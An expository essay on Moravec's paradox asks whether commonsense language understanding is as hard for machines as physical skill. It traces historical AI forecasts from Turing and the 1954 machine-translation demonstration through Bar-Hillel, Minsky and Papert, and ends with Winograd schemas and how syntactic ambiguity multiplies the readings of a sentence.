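# Whether commonsense language is as hard for machines as physical skill, and what that means for robotics forecasts

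## Moravec's paradox and the argument from language models to robots

Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines reach adult level in formal reasoning more easily than they reach a one-year-old's level in perception and movement. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, stated it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, in a passage that *On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) quotes at length. Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was hard, and perhaps impossible, to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving about.

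Moravec watched the gap between machine reasoning and physical skill emerge in the laboratory. By 1965, he recounts in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. The gap remained two decades later. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level when someone typed in the moves, but roboticists could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces.

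Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have competed for about a billion years to act quickly and correctly on incomplete perceptions, so the sensory and motor parts of the human brain are highly refined, and they work mostly without our awareness. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. He concluded that it is "not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do ...". If he is right, the effort a task takes us is a poor guide to its difficulty. Long division tires us more than catching a ball because our brains are less refined for it.

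Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, apply common sense to ambiguous everyday sentences. This ability does not fit neatly into either half of the paradox, because it is neither formal reasoning nor movement. People who try to forecast robotics disagree about whether it belongs with the tasks that are easy for machines or the ones that are hard.

### Three readings of the paradox

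People use "Moravec's paradox" for at least three claims, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

Moravec himself was mainly making a claim about computing cost, and he attached numbers to it. The human retina, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reckoned, detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

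10⁶ detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole of it. From 1960 to 1990, by his account, the typical AI program had about 1 MIPS to run on. That was enough to reason about a small set of clean facts and a thousand times too little to do the work of one retina. The step from retina to brain is rough, of course. Anders Sandberg, whose remarks appear beside those of Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, counted signals between groups of cortical cells instead and got a figure a hundred times higher.

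In the much broader popular version of the paradox, whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, presents it roughly this way, contrasting chess and mathematics with making a peanut butter sandwich or washing the dishes. The blog post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* distinguishes this version from the original and points to tasks that break the pattern. Single-digit arithmetic is easy for both people and computers, while the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through many cities) is hard for both. Such cases are dull and easily forgotten, so the pattern looks stronger than it is. They don't undermine the claim about how much computation tasks need, because that claim compares two families of tasks and doesn't imply a correlation across all tasks.

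The paradox is also used to forecast that machines will take over reasoning first and physical work last. Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks, which he expected the water to cover within another half century. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, uses similar logic to predict that software engineering and the abstract parts of research will be automated early, while car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons will hold out longer. The newsletter Interconnects has described the paradox as a "wall" that would keep robotics from taking off. Such forecasts also need a premise about what is holding the hard tasks back and how fast that obstacle is shrinking. For Moravec the obstacle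 was computing power, which he estimated had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years. Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, denies that the paradox has any predictive power.

These readings can lead to different conclusions about everyday language. Talking feels effortless, as walking does, so on the popular version it should be hard for machines. But language is also recent in evolutionary terms, as algebra is, so on Moravec's own explanation it might be easy. How much computation it requires is a separate question, which someone would have to answer by measurement.

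### Formal reasoning, common sense and physical skill

Formal reasoning means using fixed rules to draw conclusions from a problem stated completely and unambiguously. Chess is the usual example. The position and the rules contain everything a player needs to find the best move, so the weight of the pieces and the identity of the opponent don't matter.

Commonsense reasoning means drawing everyday conclusions from unstated knowledge of objects, people and events. People use it constantly to understand ordinary sentences. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of someone who sticks a pin in a carrot, pulls the pin out and reports that "it had a hole". Grammatically, "it" could refer to the pin, but readers assume it means the carrot without noticing the ambiguity, because they know what pins and carrots are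 like.

Physical skill means sensing a real environment and moving a body in it, in real time, to bring about a result. Washing a greasy pan, for example, requires gripping a slippery object firmly enough but not too firmly, and a correction that comes half a second late may be useless.

Another of Davis and Marcus's examples requires both common sense and physical skill. A guest at a party asks a robot waiter for a glass of wine. The robot picks up a glass and sees that it is cracked, or that there is a dead cockroach at the bottom. It should not pour the wine and serve it. The guest never mentioned cracks or cockroaches, so the robot has to use general knowledge of what guests want to infer that this glass won't do. It also has to notice the crack, put the glass down without breaking it, and find another. A machine could be very good at judging whether anyone would want wine from a cracked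 glass and still be very bad at carrying a glass across a room.

A language model is a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers linked by simple calculations) that learns to predict the next piece of text. Gurevich and Blass describe it as basically two files. One is huge and reflects the training data. The other is a short algorithm that uses the first to extend a text by one word, or part of a word, at a time. Developers usually then train the network further to follow instructions and to reason.

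A robot foundation model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers train it on broad data, then adapt it to particular tasks.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Erdil estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. A person lives for roughly 10⁹ seconds before the age of 30, so a human brain's "training" takes somewhere between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a total over 30 years of learning, whereas Moravec's figures are for the speed a machine needs while it is working. A task can require a lot of training compute but little speed, or the reverse.

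### The argument from language to robots

In January 2025 a user called wallflower posted an essay about Moravec's paradox and robotics on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One of the replies, by a commenter named no_op, took issue with a common piece of reasoning. It runs as follows: language models are good at reasoning, reasoning is on the easy side of the paradox, and so their success is no reason to expect progress with robots. In the shorthand of this debate, tasks on the easy side are "Moravec-easy" and tasks on the hard side, perception and movement, are "Moravec-hard". no_op argued that language models had been put on the wrong side. In steps, the argument is this:

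1. Formal reasoning over unambiguous problems is computationally cheap. Machines were already doing it in the 1970s.
2. Many early AI researchers expected commonsense reasoning over ambiguous language to need only a small addition to formal reasoning, and they were wrong.
3. Language models can now do this kind of commonsense reasoning.
4. What language models do is therefore Moravec-hard.
5. If there is now enough computing power for major progress on one Moravec-hard problem, there is a good chance that there will soon be enough for others, robotics included.

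The comment is two paragraphs long and cites no data. Its conclusion is also modest, offering only "a good chance" without specifying a date or a particular robot. But its steps rely on quite different kinds of evidence, and someone could accept the first four and reject the last.

### What kind of evidence bears on each step

The evidence that formal reasoning takes little computing power comes from records of which programs ran on which machines. One of Moravec's examples is EQP, a theorem prover that ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer in 1996 and proved a conjecture in algebra that had eluded mathematicians for sixty years. Chess at the highest level took far more power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the entire brain. The power needed therefore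 depends on how well the program has to perform, and also on what counts as formal reasoning. Another commenter in wallflower's thread recalled that OpenAI's o3 model had needed about $10,000 of computing to reach human performance on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule from examples.

The best evidence of what early researchers expected of common sense is what they wrote at the time; later recollections are useful but partisan. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec accused Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John McCarthy, three founders of the field, of a "giant mistake" in thinking they could get full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of thought. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, remembers McCarthy, his own adviser, holding that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI but that some theoretical breakthroughs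 were missing. McCarthy's own *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) support the part about hardware. He thought that the computers of the day could achieve human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. That belief, even if mistaken, differs from thinking that common sense would be a small addition to logic, because a researcher can believe both that a problem needs little computing power and that nobody yet has the ideas to solve it.

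Whether language models can do commonsense reasoning should be tested, preferably with many sentences worded in ways that the models cannot have memorised. Single conversations quickly go out of date as evidence. In April 2024 Gurevich and Blass told Google's Gemini that they had put two animals of one kind and three of another into a closed space, and asked how many there would be. Gemini answered five, and gave the same answer when asked how many there would be a month later, without mentioning predators or births. Its answers had already improved when they tried again in early May. The first person to reply to no_op objected that there was no consensus on whether language models succeed at common sense at all.

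No_op's claim that this ability is Moravec-hard is partly about classification, and Moravec's own writings support that classification. In 1991 he listed common-sense knowledge alongside perception and movement among the things at which average computers were "a million times less capable" than people. His example was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, still expected "comprehensive verbal common sense" to go on eluding reasoning programs. But his classification of a problem is weak evidence of how hard it is. Judging that requires comparing language with physical skill directly, by evolutionary age, by the computation each takes and by the data available for learning it. Erdil, for one, ranks language as the easier of the two.

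The final step, from computing power for language to computing power for robots, depends on whether progress in different fields follows hardware. Moravec offered several cases where it seemed to. For example, programs that read printed text became good when computers reached about 10 MIPS, and vehicles could follow roads at about 100. Hanson replied that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they looked limited by processing speed, and had gone into areas they thought were limited by knowledge, where faster machines need not help much. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were suddenly given enormous computers, but he still thought computing power set the pace of progress. McCarthy had been even more sceptical in 1976, doubting that existing ideas would be adequate even with a billion times the processing power.

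In robotics the missing knowledge would mostly be data. A commenter in wallflower's thread pointed out that billions of people have been producing text for decades, while the largest robot dataset he knew of held about a million recorded movements. If data is the constraint, having enough computing power for language is weak evidence of when robots will arrive. No_op also did not specify which kind of computing power was meant. A developer can train a model for months in a data centre, but a robot with a pan slipping in its hand has to compute its next movement immediately.

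The same commenter who doubted the consensus on common sense also argued that the enormous amount of computing language models need could just as well be a sign that physical skill needs vastly more. Two hard problems can differ by several orders of magnitude in the computing they require.

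## What AI researchers expected of language and common sense, 1948 to 1994

The second step of no_op's argument is that many early AI researchers wrongly took common sense to be a small addition to formal reasoning. If they did, language belongs with vision and movement among the abilities whose difficulty surprised researchers. But a researcher could expect language to be easy without thinking of it as an extension of logic, or be sure that logic was the right tool and still expect the work to take decades.

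One of the earliest opinions on record is in Alan Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, where he considered what a machine with a brain but no body might learn to do. His candidates were chess and other games, cryptography, mathematics, translating languages and learning them. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive because it is the most human of these activities, but it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible. Turing thus tied language to physical skill forty years before Moravec's book. The report did not appear in print until the late 1960s, so he can't have influenced many people.

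### The translation forecasts of 1954

The boldest early forecasts about language came with a public demonstration in New York on 7 January 1954, when an IBM 701 computer translated Russian sentences into English. According to Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the Georgetown University linguist Leon Dostert went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic. He left convinced, and decided that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. He ran the project with Cuthbert Hurd of IBM. Their program had six rules and 250 dictionary entries (word stems and endings), and the organisers said it translated more than sixty sentences. Most were short statements about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes."

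The rules give a good idea of how the designers understood ambiguity. The Russian word *o* can mean "about" or "of", and IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954) explains how the program selected one. The dictionary entry for *o* carried the code 141, which made the machine look back for a word with the code 241 or 242. The word *nauka* ("science") carried 242, which selected "of", so *nauka o* was translated as "science of". The stem *ugl-* can mean "angle" or "coal", and the program used the ending to select the meaning, translating *ugla* as "angle" and *uglya* as "coal". In both cases the program resolved the ambiguity by checking neighbouring words or endings, without any stored facts about coal, angles or science.

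Dostert extrapolated a long way from this demonstration. IBM quoted him as predicting that machine translation might well be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages "five, perhaps three years hence." He estimated that scientific and technical literature might take as many as 100 rules. According to Hutchins, nearly all the newspapers reported his figure of 100 rules for 20,000 words, which is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with only about 17 times as many rules. Hurd said IBM would design a computer specially for translation, which should be ready in three to five years. Dostert expected everyday language to come a little later. He assumed that the work would begin with a separate dictionary for each technical field, and that experience with these would teach researchers enough to deal with unpredictable words like "charleyhorse" (a muscle cramp).

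Some people were more careful. Dostert called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and the following month the journalist Neil Macdonald used the comparison to stress how much work remained. Few reporters repeated IBM's statement that even this small segment of two languages had needed two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile. Hutchins points out that nobody knows how confident Dostert was in his guess about the 100 rules.

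Still, the people in charge of the work made dated, numerical forecasts that the problem of language would soon be solved. It is less clear whether they expected *formal reasoning* to solve it. IBM described the computer as handling logic instead of mathematics, but the logic consisted of looking up codes, and the program drew no conclusions about anything the sentences mentioned.

### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

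The most careful early argument that language would be hard for machines came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist. In 1951 he received the first research appointment in machine translation, at MIT, to survey the field's prospects. By his own account he never wrote a translation program. His views were moderate at first. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, Bar-Hillel (1954) included imagination and knowledge of the author's background among the things a translator of novels needs. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he had given up all hope for literature and was aiming at technical prose. By 1959 he was much more pessimistic. On 15 February, a few weeks after Dostert's longer deadline had passed, Bar-Hillel (1959) told the US Office of Naval Research in *Report on the State of Machine Translation* that fully automatic, high-quality translation was an unreasonable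 aim.

His best-known argument appeared the next year in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). He asked readers to imagine a story in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." He assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader of English knows at once that the box is in a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example.

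Bar-Hillel was attacking a theory of ambiguity that the mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed in July 1949, in a memorandum to some two hundred acquaintances that did much to start machine translation research. Weaver suggested that an ambiguous word becomes unambiguous once one can see enough words on either side of it, say N, and that the practical problem was to find out how small N could be. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds only for intelligent readers, who already know that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. That knowledge isn't in the text, so a computer could take in the whole paragraph, or a whole book, and still lack it. He allowed that "The box was in the pen" might come from a fairy tale or a dream, in which case the box could be in a writing pen. The reader's conclusion is therefore very probable but not certain.

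A variant shows why word-matching fails. A program might learn that "pen" near "inkstand" means the writing tool. It would then translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but "The inkstand was in the pen" incorrectly, because both sentences contain the same words.

Colleagues who heard Bar-Hillel's argument first asked why one shouldn't simply give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical" because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when needed rather than storing them all. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might make such inferences too, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them in the same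 circumstances as a person. The lack of a proposal is a strong reason to think the problem was unsolved in 1960, but it gives only weak support to the word "imaginable", since someone could still have proposed a solution later.

He also explained why researchers kept overrating their progress. Take a Russian sentence of twenty words whose possible English versions, counting every combination of word meanings, number a few tens of thousands. A program that leaves only four words ambiguous, with three meanings each, cuts this to

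3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 versions.

Bar-Hillel called the impression that nearly all the work is done an instance of the "80% fallacy", because the last fifth of a job may take many times the effort of the first four fifths. He thought a few per cent would remain out of reach. He also put the state of the art at five or six ambiguous words per sentence, not four.

Bar-Hillel admitted that he didn't know how often such sentences occur, and that whole scientific articles might contain none. In practice, he concluded, a human editor would have to check the output. In the same survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) held that commercial translation done partly by machine was attainable in the near future. But his example does make common sense central to understanding language. The common sense it requires is knowledge of the sizes of physical objects,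 such as whether a box fits into a playpen, and not the physical skill of putting the box there.

Bar-Hillel (1962) described those who shared his view that machines would never match qualified human translators as "a small but apparently growing minority". He had an interest in presenting himself as a lone voice, but the remark is contemporary evidence that most people in the field were still more hopeful. Oettinger (1963) accepted the main points of his critique and blamed the high hopes on overzealous propagandists on both sides of the Iron Curtain and on potential users who wanted to believe them.

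In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised US government agencies, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive. The committee saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation, and it judged that early results on simple or selected texts had been deceptively encouraging. Its findings show that Dostert's forecast failed, but not that a lack of common sense was the cause, because the programs also had trouble with grammar, as Bar-Hillel himself had stressed.

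### Logic, common sense and the twenty-year forecasts

Machine translation and AI soon became separate fields. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that researchers at first considered translation part of developing machine intelligence, but that it turned into computational linguistics. The people who called their work artificial intelligence were mostly writing programs to prove theorems, play games and solve puzzles. Newell had been one of them from the start and warns readers that he is "not just a participant but a partisan".

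John McCarthy came closest to stating the view that no_op attributes to early researchers. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), he proposed a program that would hold everyday facts as sentences of formal logic and deduce from them what to do. In this design, common sense uses the same methods of deduction as a mathematical proof and differs only in its premises. But McCarthy treated finding a way to express those premises as a separate research problem from writing better problem-solving programs. Newell says very few people took it up. He writes that McCarthy had called for programs with more general abilities "early enough", but that the field did not shift noticeably towards common sense until the mid-1960s, when it began with toy problems such as how a monkey can reach a bunch of bananas. Newell describes what the early programs couldn't do as "the wide range of presumably trivial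 tasks" that make up common sense. The word "presumably" suggests that he and his colleagues had thought these tasks trivial, though he was writing more than twenty years later.

In the most famous forecast of the period, Herbert Simon, Newell's long-time collaborator, declared that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, dates this to 1960, while others quote it from 1965. She also cites Claude Shannon, who in 1961 expected something not too far from the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years, and Marvin Minsky, who predicted a few years later that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". All three forecasts implicitly include language, since people use it in most kinds of work. But they don't separate it from other abilities,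 so they are poor evidence of how hard the three researchers thought language was compared with chess or walking.

Simon also said that nothing of interest in cognition takes less than a tenth of a second, which is about how long people need to recognise their own mothers. Mitchell reads this as permission to ignore unconscious perception and study only the reasoning that comes after it. The remark shows that Simon set perception aside, but it isn't evidence that he did the same with language, although much of what readers do with an ambiguous pronoun is also quick and unconscious.

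The researchers who fit no_op's description best worked on theorem proving in the second half of the 1960s. In 1965 the logician J. A. Robinson published resolution, a proof method well suited to computers. For a time, Newell writes, it seemed that theorem-proving engines would be central to any general AI system, and researchers extended them to answering questions and planning the actions of robots. This was an attempt to get everyday reasoning by adding facts to a logic program, and within a few years it had failed. The programs treated every statement in their database alike, with no way to select the ones relevant to the problem, and the number of possible deductions exploded. In Newell's judgement they could handle only trivial tasks.

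Critics of AI drew the line between easy and hard elsewhere. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then at MIT, attacked the field in papers of 1965 and 1967. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), a hostile paper by the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert, reduces his case to three theses: there is a limit in principle to what computers can do; AI research had stagnated after its early successes; and programs were already close to their limit in playing chess, recognising faces, translating languages and similar tasks. If this summary is accurate, Dreyfus was right that translation would be hard, but he put chess in the same class. He also doubted that a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Because he was pessimistic about nearly everything, his views are weak evidence that language is especially hard. Mitchell notes that he later singled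 out common sense as the unexpected obstacle.

Papert objected that Dreyfus asked yes-or-no questions where the sensible ones were about degree, and drew conclusions about all computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade. Papert did not claim that language was easy. Even if a task was beyond existing computers, he wrote, one could still ask whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Nearly sixty years later, no_op was asking a similar question. Papert also had a point about chess, since a chess program had beaten Dreyfus by the time he wrote.

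### The MIT proposal of 1970

By the end of 1970 Papert and Minsky regarded common sense as a central problem of the field. In their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970), they asked the US defence research agency to fund work on it. They reported that writing programs for hard technical problems had become "almost routine", as long as the knowledge required was of a restricted kind. Programs did well by human standards on games and puzzles. But wherever a problem called for some understanding of space, time or people's desires, "today's programs hardly approach the competence of a small child." Moravec made a very similar contrast eighteen years later, but his child was a one-year-old and the hard skills were perception and movement, whereas Minsky and Papert's child was about six and listening to a story.

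Minsky and Papert discussed the fable in which a fox flatters a crow into singing so that the crow drops its meat. A child can say whether the fox thought the crow had a lovely voice, but no program at the time could. They argued that the machine lacked any knowledge of flattery, and of the fact that people make statements for purposes other than telling the truth. In their view, the obstacle was not English, since the question is just as hard when the fable is retold in the simplest possible sentences. Nor was it choosing between the dictionary meanings of words or a lack of powerful logic.

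In another of their examples, Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. A program that takes her at her word will record something false about the ball. Attaching a probability to her statement doesn't help. Recording that "Janet thinks it is not a nice ball" is also wrong, because she may like the ball very much. The program has to recognise that she is bargaining. It also needs a model of Bill, who may or may not see through her, to follow what happens next. This example goes well beyond Bar-Hillel's playpen because the missing knowledge concerns motives, which no table of the sizes of objects would supply.

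The proposal is the best contemporary evidence both for and against no_op's claim. Two leaders of the field said in 1970 that ordinary language needed a kind of knowledge nobody had assembled, which counts against the claim. But they also complained that they were nearly alone, which supports it. Dozens and perhaps hundreds of people were working on methods of deduction, they wrote, while "the problem of knowledge is almost universally shunned." They suspected that theorem proving had become a serious diversion of effort. A typical program would do a presentable job with a few statements, such as that pencils are at desks and desks are in houses, but would slow to a halt as its makers relaxed the restrictions.

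Minsky and Papert were still optimistic. Their list of what a machine would need to know to follow Janet's story included time, ownership, anger and the relative value of food and toys. They admitted that the list seemed endless but said it was "only large", and they were convinced that less than a million statements would be enough to orient a powerful intelligence in the real world. Collecting them would take many years of work, as an encyclopedia does. Bar-Hillel had thought such an encyclopedia was a fantasy, so the disagreement was now about how big the job was rather than whether common sense was hard. Their main example, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, held impressive conversations about toy blocks, but they warned that it would do less well if the human operator changed the subject.

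They also compared two theories of how AI would progress. The first was that progress would come from faster or differently built computers and better search methods, and the second was that it would come from better ways of representing and using knowledge. They thought the contrast was something of a caricature, but they leaned heavily towards the second theory. They supposed that even a very simple deductive program might be adequate if it had enough knowledge.

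Minsky and Papert also saw language and vision as closely related. They found that the difficulties in learning, vision, planning, natural language and stories "cluster around a few common centers", chiefly the problem of getting different kinds of knowledge to work together. A program looking at a desk has to use what it knows about shadows and books to decide whether a faint line is an edge, much as a reader uses what he knows about crows and foxes to understand a story about them. Their list did not include skilled movement. They thought their robot arms were adequate for the moment, and said they weren't confident of having even the roots of a decisive theory of coordinated action. This early grouping supports no_op in putting common sense together with perception, but gives little support for including movement, the other half of physical skill.

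### Where later writers put language

By 1983, five years before Moravec's *Mind Children*, the idea that reasoning is easy for machines and perception hard was familiar enough for Newell to call it a "myth". He traced it to the rivalry of 1955 to 1965 between AI researchers, who wrote problem-solving programs, and engineers working on pattern recognition. To the AI researchers, recognising letters or sounds seemed intellectually trivial. "Just because of that", he says, a myth grew up that the higher reasoning functions were fairly easy to automate and that the functions people share with other animals were very hard. He gives no evidence that the myth is false, but his account lends some support to Narayanan's argument in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that the paradox reflects what AI researchers have found worth working on.

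Language has no obvious place in Newell's story, because people don't share it with other animals. He discusses it separately, as a development of the 1970s, and there his view is much closer to no_op's. He writes that understanding even the simplest sentences or short stories seemed to take a great deal of knowledge and inference, and he counts this as "an important discovery", which implies that researchers hadn't expected it. They came to see story understanding as a way to study the essence of general intelligence, and for a while many of them wrote programs that did nothing else.

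Minsky's later slogan was that "easy things are hard", meaning that people are least aware of what their minds do best. In explaining it, Mitchell lists carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, along with making sense of a scene and walking down a crowded pavement. She lists translating between hundreds of languages, like chess, among the things that turned out to be relatively easier. So as late as 2021, a single writer could count one language task as hard and another as easy. Turing had made a similar division, judging translation more feasible for a bodiless machine than learning a language. Bar-Hillel would have objected that a good translator needs the same common sense as anyone else, and his playpen sentence is a strong example. But translation programs became useful long before they handled every such sentence correctly.

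Moravec considered common sense hard for machines, but he expected roboticists to supply it. In *Mind Children* he described commonsense knowledge as frustratingly elusive in reasoning programs. Roboticists were working from the bottom up, building machines that could see and move, and he thought they would eventually meet the reasoning programs more than half way and bring common sense with them.

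Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots at MIT, went further in the same direction. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that evolution took an immensely long time to produce animals that could move about and react to a changing world, and very little time after that to produce language and expert knowledge. He inferred that language, reasoning and problem solving are all pretty simple once a creature can act and react. This is the reverse of no_op's ranking. If Brooks is right, language models were built without the hard part of intelligence, and their success is a small step compared with what remains.

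The psychologist Steven Pinker sided with no_op on this. In *The Language Instinct* (1994) he wrote that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard. He said that any four-year-old can recognise a face, lift a pencil, walk across a room and answer a question, and that these abilities solve some of the hardest engineering problems ever conceived. He did not distinguish answering a question from the other three. However, the list comes from a popular book about language, and he offered no measure by which answering a question is as hard as lifting a pencil.

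Moravec and Brooks both expected machines to become competent in the physical world before they acquired common sense or language. Language models acquired both largely from text, while household robots were still clumsy. That counts against the idea that a machine must learn to act before it can talk sensibly. It also weakens one natural reason for expecting robots to come next. If common sense had required a working body, a machine with common sense would already have had one.

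### Who made the mistake

No_op's word "many" is defensible. Dostert and Hurd gave dates and numbers, most people in machine translation were still hopeful in the early 1960s, and a good part of the AI field spent the rest of the decade improving deduction while neglecting knowledge. The testimony about these majorities comes mostly from people who disagreed with them, but Bar-Hillel and the MIT group were criticizing different communities, and Newell, who had no reason to flatter either, remembers the need for knowledge as a discovery. The narrower claim, that common sense would be a *small addition to formal reasoning*, fits fewer people. It describes the theorem-proving researchers of the late 1960s well and McCarthy only in part. It doesn't describe the machine translation researchers of 1954, who hardly used formal reasoning, or Turing, Bar-Hillel and, by 1970, Minsky and Papert.

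The mistake was also mainly about knowledge. Those who underestimated language thought a few rules or a good proof procedure would be enough. Their critics answered that a machine would have to know an enormous number of things about boxes, crows and bargaining children. Hardly anyone in these exchanges said that computers were too slow. Papert raised the possibility in 1968, but two years later he and Minsky thought missing knowledge was the more likely obstacle. The early failures are therefore good evidence that commonsense language was hard, but they don't show whether a lack of computing power made it hard, as no_op's argument from language to robots requires.

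## Why ambiguous language defeated hand-written rules

Bar-Hillel's playpen sentence leaves out the fact that settles its meaning. Working through one such sentence clarifies what a program would need in order to supply that fact.

### The trophy and the suitcase

Winograd schemas test this ability. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, define a schema as a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words and contain an ambiguity, usually a pronoun, which readers resolve in opposite ways. They named it after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU and published the first example. One of their own examples is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Readers take "it" to mean the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", they take it to mean the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers can't be using it to choose between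 the two meanings.

Davis (2011), in *Qualitative Spatial Reasoning in Interpreting Text and Narrative*, worked out what does. On his analysis, to say that something doesn't fit because it is too big is to say that it doesn't fit, that nothing bigger would fit either, and that something smaller would. Applying this to both words and both candidates gives four readings:

| Word | "It" is the trophy | "It" is the suitcase |
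|---|---|---|
| big | No bigger trophy would fit, but some smaller one would. Possible. | No bigger suitcase would hold the trophy, but some smaller one would. Impossible. |
| small | No smaller trophy would fit, but some bigger one would. Impossible. | No smaller suitcase would hold the trophy, but some bigger one would. Possible. |

The unstated fact is that a small enough trophy fits into any suitcase, and a big enough suitcase holds any trophy. This rules out a different reading in each row, so changing the word flips the answer.

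Davis then tried to define "bigger" and found it surprisingly difficult. Volume doesn't work as a definition, because a long, thin trophy can be too big for a suitcase that would hold a squat one of greater volume. The three other definitions he considered also had problems. Even "doesn't fit" has three meanings, depending on whether the suitcase is empty, has to hold clothes as well, or is already partly packed. A program can resolve the pronoun without settling any of this, because the wrong reading is impossible under all four definitions of size.

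In Winograd's original example, town councillors refuse angry demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocated it. The reading that people reject in each version is unlikely, though not impossible. Levesque and colleagues concede that the councillors of some bizarre town might advocate violence and refuse the permit to express that view. A program therefore needs to know how councils and demonstrators usually behave, and its conclusion can only be probable.

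Levesque and colleagues also tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve by word association. They rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", because "pregnant" appears near "women" in print far more often than near "pills". They thought a large collection of English text would probably not help much with the sentences that remained, an expectation that language models have since tested.

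### How readings multiply

A pronoun with two candidates gives a program only two readings to consider. Other ambiguities combine with one another, and the number of readings then grows very fast. Church and Patil (1982), in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, begin with the instruction "Put the block in the box on the table." Either the block goes into the box that is on the table, or the block that is in the box goes onto the table. Adding "in the kitchen" gives five readings:

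- The block goes into the box, and both "on the table" and "in the kitchen" describe the box.
- The block goes into the box, which is on the table that is in the kitchen.
- The block that is in the box goes onto the table in the kitchen.
- The block that is in the box and on the table goes into the kitchen.
- The block that is in the box that is on the table goes into the kitchen.

The count follows from choosing which phrase names the destination. The phrases before it describe the block, and those after it describe the destination. A noun followed by 0, 1, 2 or 3 such phrases has 1, 1, 2 or 5 readings of its own. Multiplying the readings on each side of the split, and adding up the box, the table and the kitchen as destinations, gives

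(1 × 2) + (1 × 1) + (2 × 1) = 5.

With a fourth phrase the sum is (1 × 5) + (1 × 2) + (2 × 1) + (5 × 1) = 14. These are the Catalan numbers, which run 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on. For *n* phrases the formula is

C(2*n*, *n*) − C(2*n*, *n* − 1),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* things out of *a*. Five phrases give 252 − 210 = 42 readings, and nine give 4,862. Church and Patil checked the prediction on strings of up to nine phrases with a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structures a sentence can have, and it found exactly these numbers.

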